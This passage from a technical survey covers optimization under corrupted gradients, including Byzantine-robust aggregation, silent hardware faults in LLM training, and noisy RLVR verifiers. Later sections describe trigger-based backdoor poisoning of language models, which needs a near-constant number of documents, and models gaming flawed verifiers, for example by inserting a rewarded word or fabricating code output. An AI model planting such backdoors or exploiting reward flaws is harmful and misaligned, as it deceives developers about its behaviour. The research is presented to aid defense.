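The noise in the first situation has σ ≈ 1, and the two minima differ by √δ·σ. Karimireddy and colleagues proved the general result. Any method whose output stays the same when the workers' identities are shuffled at every step has, on some strongly convex problem, an excess loss of at least the order of

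δσ²/μ.

This result covers Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and every other rule that uses only the current messages. It is a worst-case result, so these methods need not fail on every problem. With normally distributed noise, for example, the median's shift is roughly proportional to δ, which is much smaller than √δ when δ is small.

### How worker momentum restores convergence

A server that records what each worker sends can easily distinguish the two situations. In the first, every worker sends x + 10 about once in 100 steps, while in the second, the same few workers send it at every step. Suppose each worker instead sends the average of its last 1,000 estimates. In the first situation, the honest workers' averages lie near x + 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. In the second, the honest workers send x and the Byzantine workers send x + 10. The median is then close to the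 true gradient in both situations.

Worker momentum achieves this with a running average on each worker:

m_i ← (1 − η)m_i + ηg_i.

The server applies a robust rule to the m_i instead of the g_i. Each m_i is a running average over about 1/η estimates, so the variance of honest messages falls to about ησ²/2. Byzantine workers can still hide within the spread of the honest messages, but only within this much smaller spread.

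To make it go to zero, Karimireddy and colleagues let η shrink with the step size, using η = 8Lγ. Over 1/η steps, the gradient moves x by about ‖∇f(x)‖/(8L), which by smoothness changes the gradient by at most about an eighth of its length. The averages therefore stay up to date while their noise disappears. For suitable aggregation rules, the number of steps needed to reach a gradient norm of ε is of order

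LΔσ²(δ + 1/N)/ε⁴.

Byzantine workers can slow training, but they don't create an error floor. With 100 workers, the bracketed term is 0.01 if all are honest and 0.11 if ten are Byzantine, so training can take 11 times as many steps. Again, adding workers barely helps once N is well above 1/δ.

The aggregation rule must become exact as the honest messages come together. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centered clipping, which starts from the previous aggregate v and computes

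v + (1/N) Σ clip(m_i − v),

where clip is gradient clipping with threshold τ. A fraction δ of Byzantine workers can then shift the result by at most δτ, and the server needs only about dN operations. The guarantee holds for δ up to 0.1, but it bounds the squared error only by 4,000δ times the mean squared distance between two honest messages. For δ = 0.1 that is 400 times this squared distance, so the theorem establishes the order of the error and says little about its size. In their image classification experiments with 25 workers, momentum generally improved every robust rule, and centered clipping came close to training without attackers.

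The theorem also assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout the run. If the set of Byzantine workers can change at each step, a worker's history can't be used to tell whether it is Byzantine now, and the lower bound δσ²/μ also applies to methods with memory.

### The floor caused by different data

Momentum does not help when honest workers' gradients differ because their data differ. Suppose there are 100 workers and no gradient noise. Ninety-nine have the loss x²/2 and send x, while the last one sends x − 10. If the last worker is honest and has unusual data, its loss is (x − 10)²/2, and the average loss has its minimum at 0.1. If it is faulty, the average loss of the honest workers has its minimum at 0. At every step, the last worker sends the same message in both cases, so its past messages can't be used to tell the cases apart.

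The heterogeneity H², the mean squared difference between the honest gradients and their average, is about 1 if the worker is honest. As in the noise example, any method must be at least 0.05 from the minimum in one of the two cases, so its squared gradient norm is at least 0.0025, or about δH²/4. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that for any method some problem leaves a squared gradient norm of order

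δH²

and an excess loss of order δH²/μ. The bound holds for any number of steps and any amount of computation, because the messages do not contain the missing information.

Such data also make the older rules fail badly. Karimireddy and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, divided it among the honest workers, and had 5 of 25 workers copy the messages of one honest worker. No filter can detect this, because the copied messages are genuine. Accuracy fell to 37 percent with Krum and 64 percent with the median, while plain averaging, which has no defense against faulty workers, still achieved 93 percent.

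An exception to the lower bound is a model large enough to fit all the honest workers' data at once. The honest workers' gradients are then all zero at the same point, and they become more alike as training approaches that point. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the floor disappears if the heterogeneity is at most B²‖∇f(x)‖², with B² below a limit proportional to 1/δ.

### Mixing the messages before aggregation

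For other problems, the best one can do is reach the floor of order δH². One way to compare rules is a robustness coefficient κ, which Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define by the inequality

‖A(v_1, …, v_N) − v̄‖² ≤ κ · (mean squared distance of the honest vectors from v̄),

where A is the aggregation rule and v̄ is the average of the honest vectors. With exact gradients, the right-hand side is at most κH², so a rule reaches the floor if κ is of order δ. No rule can have a κ below δ/(1 − 2δ). The trimmed mean comes close to this when δ is well below 1/2. For Krum, the median and the geometric median, κ stays of order 1 even if δ is tiny, because they can ignore honest workers who differ from the rest.

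Bucketing, the remedy of Karimireddy and colleagues, randomly divides the workers into groups of s, averages the vectors within each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. Averaging reduces the variance among the vectors by a factor of s, but a single Byzantine worker corrupts its group's average. If 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine and s = 2, up to 10 of the 50 averages are wrong. In the experiment with copied messages, groups of two raised the accuracy from 37 to 53 percent for Krum, from 64 to 79 percent for the median, and from 79 to 91 percent for the geometric median.

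The guarantee for bucketing holds only on average over the random groupings. Allouah and colleagues replaced them with nearest neighbor mixing, which has no randomness. It replaces each vector with the average of its N − q nearest neighbors, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. This changes the coefficient from κ to at most

8δ(κ + 1)/(1 − δ),

which is of order δ for any rule whose κ is bounded. For δ = 0.01 and κ = 1, the new coefficient is at most 0.16, but for δ = 0.1 the bound is 1.8, which is no improvement. Finding the neighbors takes about dN² operations.

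The method did better in experiments than this bound suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained an image network on MNIST with very uneven data across 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and tried five attacks. The table gives each combination's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most. Ordinary training without faults reached 98 percent.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest neighbor mixing |
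|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

The trimmed mean alone has nearly the best possible κ, yet it reached only 27 percent. Because κ describes the worst case over all possible vectors, it is a poor guide to which rule will do well in practice.

### The best known bounds

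Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, asked how quickly a method can approach the floor. For non-convex losses and rules with coefficient κ, they show that the floor for the squared gradient norm is of order κH², and that getting within ε of the corresponding gradient norm takes at least the order of

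LΔσ²(κ + 1/((1 − δ)N))/ε⁴ + LΔ/ε²

queries. They also give a method that matches this up to logarithmic factors. For strongly convex losses, a gap remains that depends on the condition number L/μ. If L/μ is 100, their bound on the gradient norm at the floor is 10 times the lower bound, and the noise terms in the number of queries are 1,000 times larger.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, allow heterogeneity that grows with the gradient, up to H² + B²‖∇f(x)‖². With exact gradients, the aggregation error is then a bias whose squared length is at most κH² + κB²‖∇f(x)‖². This is the condition that Ajalloeian and Stich used for biased gradients, with ζ² = κH² and m = κB². Their floor ζ²/(1 − m) becomes

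κH²/(1 − κB²),

and this is also the order that Ruan and colleagues obtain for SGD with worker momentum. For κ = 0.1 and H = 1 it is 0.1 if B = 0 and 0.2 if B² = 5, and there is no guarantee if B² is 10 or more. Without momentum, σ² is added to H² in the numerator. If H = 0 and κB² is small enough, momentum removes the floor altogether, as in the case of a model that fits all the data.

Their experiments separate the two causes. In one MNIST test without an attack, the workers had very different data and used batches of 64. Momentum made almost no difference there, and a gap with ordinary averaging remained. When the data were similar and each batch contained a single example, momentum closed most of the gap.

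Ruan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, using an aggregation rule designed to make the largest error that κ permits. The bounds therefore show that no better guarantee follows from κ alone, but a specific rule such as the trimmed mean may have a lower floor.

When workers hold different data, a robust rule can return the wrong average even if there are no attackers. Suppose 90 workers send 0 and 10 send 1. A rule with a finite κ that tolerates 10 Byzantine workers must return exactly 0, because the 90 might be all the honest workers, and a finite κ allows no error when the honest workers all send the same value. If all 100 workers are honest, the correct average is 0.1.

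Newer work applies the same ideas to other optimizers. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) has the server combine the workers' momentum with a robust rule before applying Muon's transformation, and proves convergence guarantees for non-convex losses. Corrupted training examples on an otherwise honest worker are a milder problem, since that worker still computes real gradients. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) concludes that Byzantine failures hurt generalization more than this kind of data corruption does.

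### Silent data corruption

In a data center whose operator controls all the machines, wrong gradients most likely come from faulty hardware. A chip can compute a wrong result without any error message, which is called silent data corruption. The cause is often a small defect that causes errors only at certain temperatures or loads, or that develops after months of use.

Large training runs have regularly encountered silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) collects figures from the developers' reports. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated that an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. These figures can include only the cases that someone noticed.

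The effect of a fault depends on which part of a number it corrupts. Flipping the last bit of 0.5 in the bfloat16 format gives about 0.504, while flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7·10^38.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, with the same data and a fixed order of operations. Healthy servers produced identical results, so any difference had to come from a fault. They measured the effects at three levels:

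- **Single computations.** When they corrected all errors after each part of a layer, 12 of the 15 servers still produced wrong values. On the worst server, 2.9 percent of the values in the forward pass of attention were wrong, while on others the share was below one in a billion. Errors came in bursts, and some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100.
- **Single training steps.** When both servers started each step from the same parameters, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1 percent of the gradient's length. On 12 of the servers it stayed below 2 percent.
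- **Whole runs.** Without any correction, the training loss in pretraining stayed nearly identical to that of the healthy server, but the parameters drifted apart. On one server nothing happened for 450 steps, and then the drift began. It proceeded at a similar speed on most servers, however frequent their errors were.

The similar speed suggests that the errors only triggered the drift, and that training itself then magnified small differences. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Training on the same data in a different order changed the model's answers at least as much as these faults did. But in some runs the loss spiked. It usually recovered, but on one server the spike came near the end of training, and the final model answered no questions correctly.

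The theory of biased gradients explains why most of these errors did little harm. An error of 5.1 percent of the gradient corresponds to a relative bias of m = 0.0026, which slows SGD by about 0.3 percent. This estimate is somewhat too low because the error is measured relative to the batch gradient, which can be mostly noise late in training. If σ = 1 and the true gradient norm is 0.1, an error of 5 percent of the batch gradient is half as long as the true gradient. Even then, SGD makes progress on average if the steps are small enough. The bound does not cover rare, very large errors, such as those that may have caused the loss spikes.

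Each model in these experiments ran on a single faulty server, so no healthy workers diluted the errors, as they would in a large run. However, the frequent comparisons left the chips less busy, which made faults rarer. One server showed hardly any errors with frequent comparisons but had a wrong gradient at every step when the comparisons were less frequent.

### How well the Byzantine model fits hardware faults

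The Byzantine model covers hardware faults because it allows any wrong value, but in most respects it is too pessimistic about them. Defective chips do not coordinate their errors or adapt them to what other workers send, and most of the measured errors were small. A method that tolerates ten coordinated attackers among 100 workers can slow training or add a bias at every step, which is a serious drawback when the goal is to protect against one defective server.

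In other respects the model is too optimistic. It assumes a reliable server and a fixed set of faulty workers, but any machine can develop a defect during a run, and some of the servers that Ma and colleagues studied had passed the tests before training. It also assumes that each worker computes its gradient separately, but large language models are spread over many chips, so one bad chip can corrupt the gradient of a whole group. Ordinary averaging needs only sums, which the network can compute while passing gradients along, whereas a median or Krum needs every worker's vector. For 1,000 workers and a billion parameters in 32-bit precision, those vectors total 4 terabytes per step, though the work can be split by coordinate or, for Krum, by computing partial distances.

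Hardware faults are much easier to detect than attacks because two healthy machines that process the same data in the same fixed order of operations get bit-for-bit identical results. A mismatch therefore indicates an error, even when gradients are noisy or the data is unusual, and finding it requires neither a majority nor a robust average.

Operators therefore test their machines and recompute results to find faults. The cloud provider studied by Ma and colleagues runs stress tests and a short training run with known results on every new server, and again whenever a customer returns one. Google used spare machines to scan for silent corruption while it trained Gemini. Ma and colleagues suggest using an extra copy of the model to repeat a different worker's computation at each step and compare the gradients. With 128 workers, this adds less than 1 percent to the computation and finds a permanent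 fault within 128 steps. A fault that affects only one step in a hundred would go unnoticed for about 12,800 steps on average. Adding checksums to matrix multiplications needs less computation, but did not detect the faults reliably in their tests.

Another approach is to recompute only when something looks wrong. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for parameter updates that resemble known effects of corruption and repeat the latest step when they find one. This limited the damage effectively when faults were intermittent, in Llama-type models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The method cannot catch errors too small to look unusual, though the measurements above suggest that most of these do little harm.

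Protection can also focus on the most vulnerable computations. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into different parts of two models of at most about a billion parameters. In the forward pass, errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly attention links the tokens, had lasting effects on training. In the backward pass, the location of the fault mattered less than the exponents of the gradient values. Recomputing the queries and keys, rescaling the gradients and monitoring for abnormal growth kept training close to a fault-free run and increased running time by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. Injected faults may differ from those of defective chips, which Ma and colleagues found come in bursts and vary greatly between servers.

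## Corrupted data, code and rewards, and convergence to the wrong objective

A robust aggregation rule compares the workers' messages, and repeating a computation compares two machines. Neither helps if every machine correctly computes the gradient of the wrong function. Suppose the clean training examples have average loss f, but a fraction δ of the data consists of corrupted examples with average loss h. If SGD draws from all the data at random, its gradient estimate has the mean

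(1 − δ)∇f(x) + δ∇h(x),

which is the exact gradient of

F(x) = (1 − δ)f(x) + δh(x).

The stochastic gradient is an unbiased estimate of ∇F, the gradient of the corrupted objective, so the classical theorems apply unchanged. However, they guarantee convergence for F instead of the intended objective f.

Take f(x) = x²/2, h(x) = (x − 10)²/2 and δ = 0.05. Then

F(x) = (x − 0.5)²/2 + 2.375,

and with suitable decreasing steps, SGD converges to 0.5. If it starts at x = 5, the training loss falls from 12.5 to 2.375 and the average gradient goes to zero, as in any successful run. At the clean minimum, x = 0, the training loss would be higher, at 2.5. A validation set from the same contaminated source has the same flaw. Only clean data would reveal the excess loss of 0.125.

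Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, calculate the shift for general smooth losses. If f has a minimum at x* with curvature matrix H, and H is positive definite, a small corrupted fraction moves the minimum by about

−δH⁻¹∇h(x*).

The shift is proportional to δ, so the excess loss on clean data is generally proportional to δ². In the example, the excess loss is 50δ², which is 0.125 when δ is 5 percent and 0.005 when δ is 1 percent. Flat directions are the most vulnerable because H⁻¹ is large there.

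When Halder and colleagues corrupted part of the pretraining data for language models, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power of the corrupted fraction. The exponent was a non-integer that changed with model size and training time, so the quadratic rule did not hold. They hypothesize that this happens because training ends before the flattest directions have converged.

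### When a biased estimate has an objective

Mixing in other data always produces the gradient of some function. Other biases may not. If the bias b(x) is the gradient of a function B, SGD minimizes f + B. This is true of every constant bias, with B(x) = ⟨b, x⟩, and of every continuous bias in one dimension. In several dimensions, a smooth bias defined everywhere is a gradient exactly when

∂b_i/∂x_j = ∂b_j/∂x_i for all i and j,

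because the order of differentiation does not matter for second derivatives of B.

If the condition fails, SGD may not be minimizing any function. Let f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)²/4 in the plane, which is minimized at every point of the unit circle, and let the bias be (−x_2, x_1). The bias is not a gradient, because its cross partial derivatives are −1 and 1. On the circle, the gradient of f is zero and the bias pushes x_t along the circle. With small steps and no noise, x_t keeps circling forever, while the loss stays close to its minimum. No function can decrease all the way around the circle, because it would have to return to its starting value.

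SGD can still converge with a bias of this kind. The rotated gradient of ‖x‖²/2 also fails the test, but x_t spiraled into the minimum when the steps were small enough.

### Robust gradients for contaminated data

When some examples may be corrupted, one can still try to estimate the clean gradient. At a fixed x, the gradient of the population loss is the mean of the gradients of individual examples. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces the average in gradient descent with a robust estimate of the mean.

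Their estimator uses the fact that corruption large enough to move the mean also increases the variance. Suppose a fraction δ of the gradients lies at distance R from the others. They shift the average by δR and add about δR² to the variance in that direction. If this extra variance may not exceed σ², the ordinary variance of clean gradients, R can be at most σ/√δ, and the shift at most

δ · σ/√δ = σ√δ.

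With σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, corrupted gradients can go undetected up to about 4.5 from the mean and shift the average by about 0.22.

The method first removes extreme outliers. It then finds the half of the directions in which the gradients vary most and takes the ordinary average in the other half, where corruption can shift the average only slightly. It repeats this on the high-variance half until only one direction is left. With enough data, the error of the estimate is of order σ√(δ log d) in d dimensions, so it hardly grows with d. For smooth, strongly convex losses and small enough δ, Prasad and colleagues prove that gradient descent with these estimates approaches the solution at a geometric rate until its error reaches a floor proportional to the error in the gradient.

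They also reconstructed partly covered photographs of faces, treating the covered pixels as outliers. The average error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction from the same basis images.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply the idea after training instead of at every step:

1. Train on all the data with any standard method.
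2. Compute the gradient of each example at the resulting parameters and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which these centered gradients vary most.
4. If the variance is suspiciously large, remove examples with large components in that direction and train again.

In the running example, the clean gradients at x = 0.5 are 0.5 and the corrupted ones are −9.5. Training stopped there because they average to zero, but the corrupted ones still stand out. Filtering by loss is less reliable than filtering by gradient. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that coordinated outliers often have a lower loss than the real data, because the model has adapted to them.

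If the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and there is enough data, Sever finds a point where the clean gradient has norm of order σ√δ, whatever the dimension. This also holds for non-convex losses. When 1 percent of the emails in a spam data set were corrupted, Sever had a test error of 7.4 percent, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 percent for other defenses. The test error without corruption was 3 percent.

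With Byzantine workers, momentum removed a floor of this order because averaging over time reduced σ. Here σ measures how much the examples themselves differ, so going through them again does not reduce it. Sever is also hard to use on large models because the matrix of gradients for a million documents and a billion parameters has 10^15 entries.

### Poison that affects only rare inputs

An attacker may not want to change the model's average behavior. In a backdoor attack, poisoned documents teach the model to behave badly only when its input contains a certain trigger phrase. Two separate parameters are enough to show why this can work with very little data. Let x control the response to ordinary inputs and z the response to inputs with the trigger, and let

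F(x, z) = (1 − δ)x²/2 + δ(z − 10)²/2.

The minimum is at x = 0 and z = 10 for every positive δ. The clean data do not constrain z, so the poisoned examples alone determine it.

If SGD uses one example per step, z moves only when that example is poisoned. With γ = 0.02, each poisoned example reduces the distance from z to 10 by 2 percent. Starting from z = 0, 13 percent of the original distance remains after 100 poisoned examples and 0.6 percent after 250, regardless of how many clean examples come between them.

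*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in language models. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers counted the backdoor as working if the model produced gibberish after the trigger.

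The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

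Real models use the same parameters for ordinary and triggered inputs, so clean data matters more than in the two-parameter example. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. More complex behavior might also require more poisoned documents.

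Averages over all the data cannot reveal such a backdoor. At a poisoned fraction of 0.0000016, changing the loss by 10 on every poisoned token changes the average by 0.000016. In the two-parameter example, the gradient's component along z is δ(z − 10), which is also only 0.000016 in size at z = 0. A point with x = 0 is therefore ε-stationary for ε = 0.0001 whether or not the model has learned the backdoor. A model can likewise be badly wrong on harmless rare inputs while its average loss is very low. Finding such errors requires testing the model on the inputs in question, but a defender does not know the attacker's trigger.

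### An averaging error in training code

Code can change the objective even when all the data is clean. When a batch is too large for memory, gradient accumulation splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the parameters. The result should equal the gradient of the whole batch. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (October 2024) reported that widely used training code produced a different gradient.

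Language-model training averages the loss over tokens. The faulty code averaged within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. Suppose a batch of 100 tokens consists of two micro-batches, one with 10 tokens and one with 90. Every token should have weight 1/100 = 0.01. Instead, the weights were

1/(2 · 10) = 0.05 and 1/(2 · 90) ≈ 0.0056,

so a token in the short micro-batch counted nine times as much as one in the long one. If the loss is (x − 1)²/2 on the 10 tokens and x²/2 on the other 90, the correct minimum is at 0.1, but this code converges to 0.5. The same error occurs when each worker averages over its own tokens and the system then averages the workers' gradients. It is small when every micro-batch contains many sequences, because their total lengths are then similar.

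Someone noticed the discrepancy in 2021, and a popular explanation was rounding error. Unsloth tested this by training with an effective batch of 16 sequences, split into different numbers of micro-batches. The loss was higher with more micro-batches, and accumulating in 32-bit precision did not help. The loss curves coincided when Unsloth stopped dividing by the number of tokens in each micro-batch, so that division was the cause. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now describes the correct method, which is to divide by the total number of prediction targets across all micro-batches.

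Unsloth also proves that the faulty loss is always too high, but only under the assumption that all sequences have the same total loss, whatever their length. If short sequences have a lower loss per token, the faulty loss is too low. If the loss per token is the same everywhere, the reported loss is correct, but the gradient can still be wrong. Comparing loss values can therefore miss this kind of error.

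### Verifier errors that only slow learning

Many language models also learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several responses to a question, and a program called a verifier gives a reward of 1 to each response it accepts and 0 to the rest. Training makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

Let π_x(a) be the probability that a model with parameters x gives the response a, and let r(a) be 1 if a is correct and 0 otherwise. The accuracy p(x) = E[r(a)] has the gradient

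∇p(x) = E[r(a)∇log π_x(a)],

called the policy gradient. SGD can sample a response and use r(a)∇log π_x(a) as an unbiased estimate, moving uphill because the aim is to increase p.

Now suppose the verifier accepts 10 percent of wrong responses and rejects 20 percent of correct ones, and that nothing else about a response affects the error. The average reward for a response is 0.8 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong, or

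0.1 + 0.7r(a).

The expected gradient estimate is therefore

0.1 · E[∇log π_x(a)] + 0.7 · ∇p(x) = 0.7 · ∇p(x).

The first term is zero because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The errors cause a purely relative bias with m = 0.3² = 0.09. If the accuracy is around one half, the errors hardly change the variance of the reward, so SGD needs 1/0.7² ≈ 2 times as many steps when noise dominates.

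In general the factor is

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR method. In its idealized model, accuracy approaches 100 percent if J is positive, stays the same on average if J is zero, and falls to zero if J is negative. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks showed the same change of direction at J = 0.

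Even when J is positive, a real run has limited time to reach the same accuracy. Many training methods also subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. If errors multiply the reward by 0.7 but leave this penalty unchanged, this is equivalent to using clean rewards with a penalty 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as strong. The optimum then changes, and longer training cannot restore it. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors lower the final accuracy of GRPO with such a penalty.

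They also propose a correction. With the error rates above, subtracting 0.1 from the reward and dividing the result by 0.7 makes it correct on average. They tested these rates on small models with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the average reward for a question but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the final accuracy on two sets of math problems.

| Model | Test | Clean rewards | With errors | With correction |
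|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |

The factor is 0.7 in every row, but the loss of accuracy ranges from less than 2 to almost 13 points, so the factor alone predicts the damage poorly. In one case the correction did better than clean rewards, which removing a bias cannot explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a form of regularization.

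### Verifier errors that change the objective

If the verifier's chance of error depends on the response, let s(a) be the probability that it accepts response a. SGD then maximizes the acceptance rate, E[s(a)], and its gradient estimates are unbiased for that objective. Suppose the error rates are as before, except that the verifier accepts every wrong response containing a certain phrase. If one in a thousand wrong responses contains the phrase at first, the false-positive rate is 10.09 percent instead of 10, which is easy to overlook. But always giving a wrong answer with the phrase yields a reward of 1, compared with an average of 0.8 for always answering correctly.

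*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) built such errors into a verifier for arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers written in a common format did the same, because the model could switch to another format and still get the full reward. Accepting approximately correct answers stopped progress early, because further accuracy no longer increased the reward.

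When a verifier accepted every response containing a particular word, the effect depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model added the word before mostly correct solutions, and its accuracy levelled off below that of a clean run. With "python", it wrote code and made up the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent for a correct verifier. A word that triggered the error only half the time did not cause this damage, because using it gave the model too little advantage.

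Similar failures occur with verifiers that nobody has tampered with. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model served as the verifier and tended to accept typical opening phrases. In the end, 94 percent of the responses consisted of "Thought Process:". In another experiment, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty responses.

Some errors that depend on the response are less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies wrong programs that pass an existing set of unit tests, rather than errors added by researchers. Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete tests for MBPP, a set of programming tasks, raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new tasks almost unchanged. The model did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests over 800 steps.

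A wrong answer key also causes errors that depend on the response, because it rewards one particular wrong answer every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some earlier work found RLVR robust to wrong keys only because many of the supposedly wrong keys were correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the model's own wrong answers as keys lowered accuracy on five math tests by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Corrections like El Mansouri and colleagues' do not solve this problem, because they assume errors depend only on whether a response is correct.

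### Biases in GRPO's own formula

GRPO can change the objective even with a perfect verifier. For each question, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which proposed Dr. GRPO, identified two biases in GRPO.

The first comes from the standard deviation. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p and the group is large, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), and the expected update is

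∇p/√(p(1 − p)).

This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO maximizes the average of this quantity over questions instead of average accuracy. Raising one question's accuracy from 1 to 2 percent counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50 to 51 percent.

Small groups weaken this bias. With eight responses and p = 0.01, 92 percent of the groups contain no correct response and produce no update. By exact calculation, a question this hard gets 1.4 times the weight of one with p = 0.5, compared with 5 times for very large groups. The extra weight on hard questions may be useful. In a simulation with 6,000 independent questions and groups of eight, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that GRPO raised the average accuracy on the hardest quarter to 99 percent within 150 steps.

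The second bias comes from dividing each response's contribution by its length. It resembles the gradient-accumulation error, except that the model can influence how much each token counts by changing the length of its responses. A wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets one tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong response of 100 tokens gets, so the model can reduce the penalty by writing more. For correct answers, the bias favors short responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this may partly explain why responses kept getting longer when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and it found a similar length bias in several public implementations of PPO, an older method.

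*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment in which training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends it when responses grow longer without becoming more accurate. But removing the length bias doesn't necessarily change other results. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct and incorrect responses both with and without the length bias and found the same trends in performance.

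### Why random rewards can raise accuracy

If a coin flip determines the reward, J and the expected policy gradient are both zero. Yet Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 500 math problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi, who report these figures, add that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

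One explanation is another bias in the update. GRPO usually limits how far the probability of each token can move before the model generates new responses, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with probability 0.9 can rise to at most 1.11 times that value, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies to it, but the lower limit still applies at 0.72. Random rewards push the token's probability up and down equally often, but the limits block some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so likely tokens become more likely on average. According to Shao and colleagues, this strengthened the Qwen model's existing tendency to reason in the style of code, which happened to help with these problems.

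However, one study found this bias too small to matter. Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could complete 54.6 percent of them from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Whichever explanation is right, higher accuracy on one test does not prove that the reward contained useful information. This weakens much of the evidence on noisy verifiers, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

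### Sampling and training with different probabilities

The policy gradient formula also assumes that the responses come from exactly the model whose gradient SGD computes. Large training systems often generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even with identical parameters, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they round differently or add numbers in a different order.

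These differences accumulate over a response. If each token's log-probability is off by 0.001 in the same direction, the probability of a 1,000-token response is off by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. If the errors have random signs, the factor is typically about 1.03.

Let μ(a) be the probability that the sampling program produces the response a. The simplest policy has one adjustable score per response and probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. For this policy, if the average reward is subtracted from each reward, the expected update is exactly the gradient of the accuracy at the sampler's probabilities μ instead of the model's own probabilities π_x. The mismatch therefore acts like a stale gradient, except that smaller steps do not reduce it.

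Multiplying each response's contribution by π_x(a)/μ(a) removes the bias, provided that the sampler can produce every response the model can:

E_μ[(π_x(a)/μ(a)) · r(a)∇log π_x(a)] = E_π[r(a)∇log π_x(a)] = ∇p(x).

When the two programs compute very different probabilities for the same responses, a few responses receive very large weights and the variance grows. Capping the weights limits the variance but brings back part of the bias. Gradient clipping similarly limits variance but adds bias.
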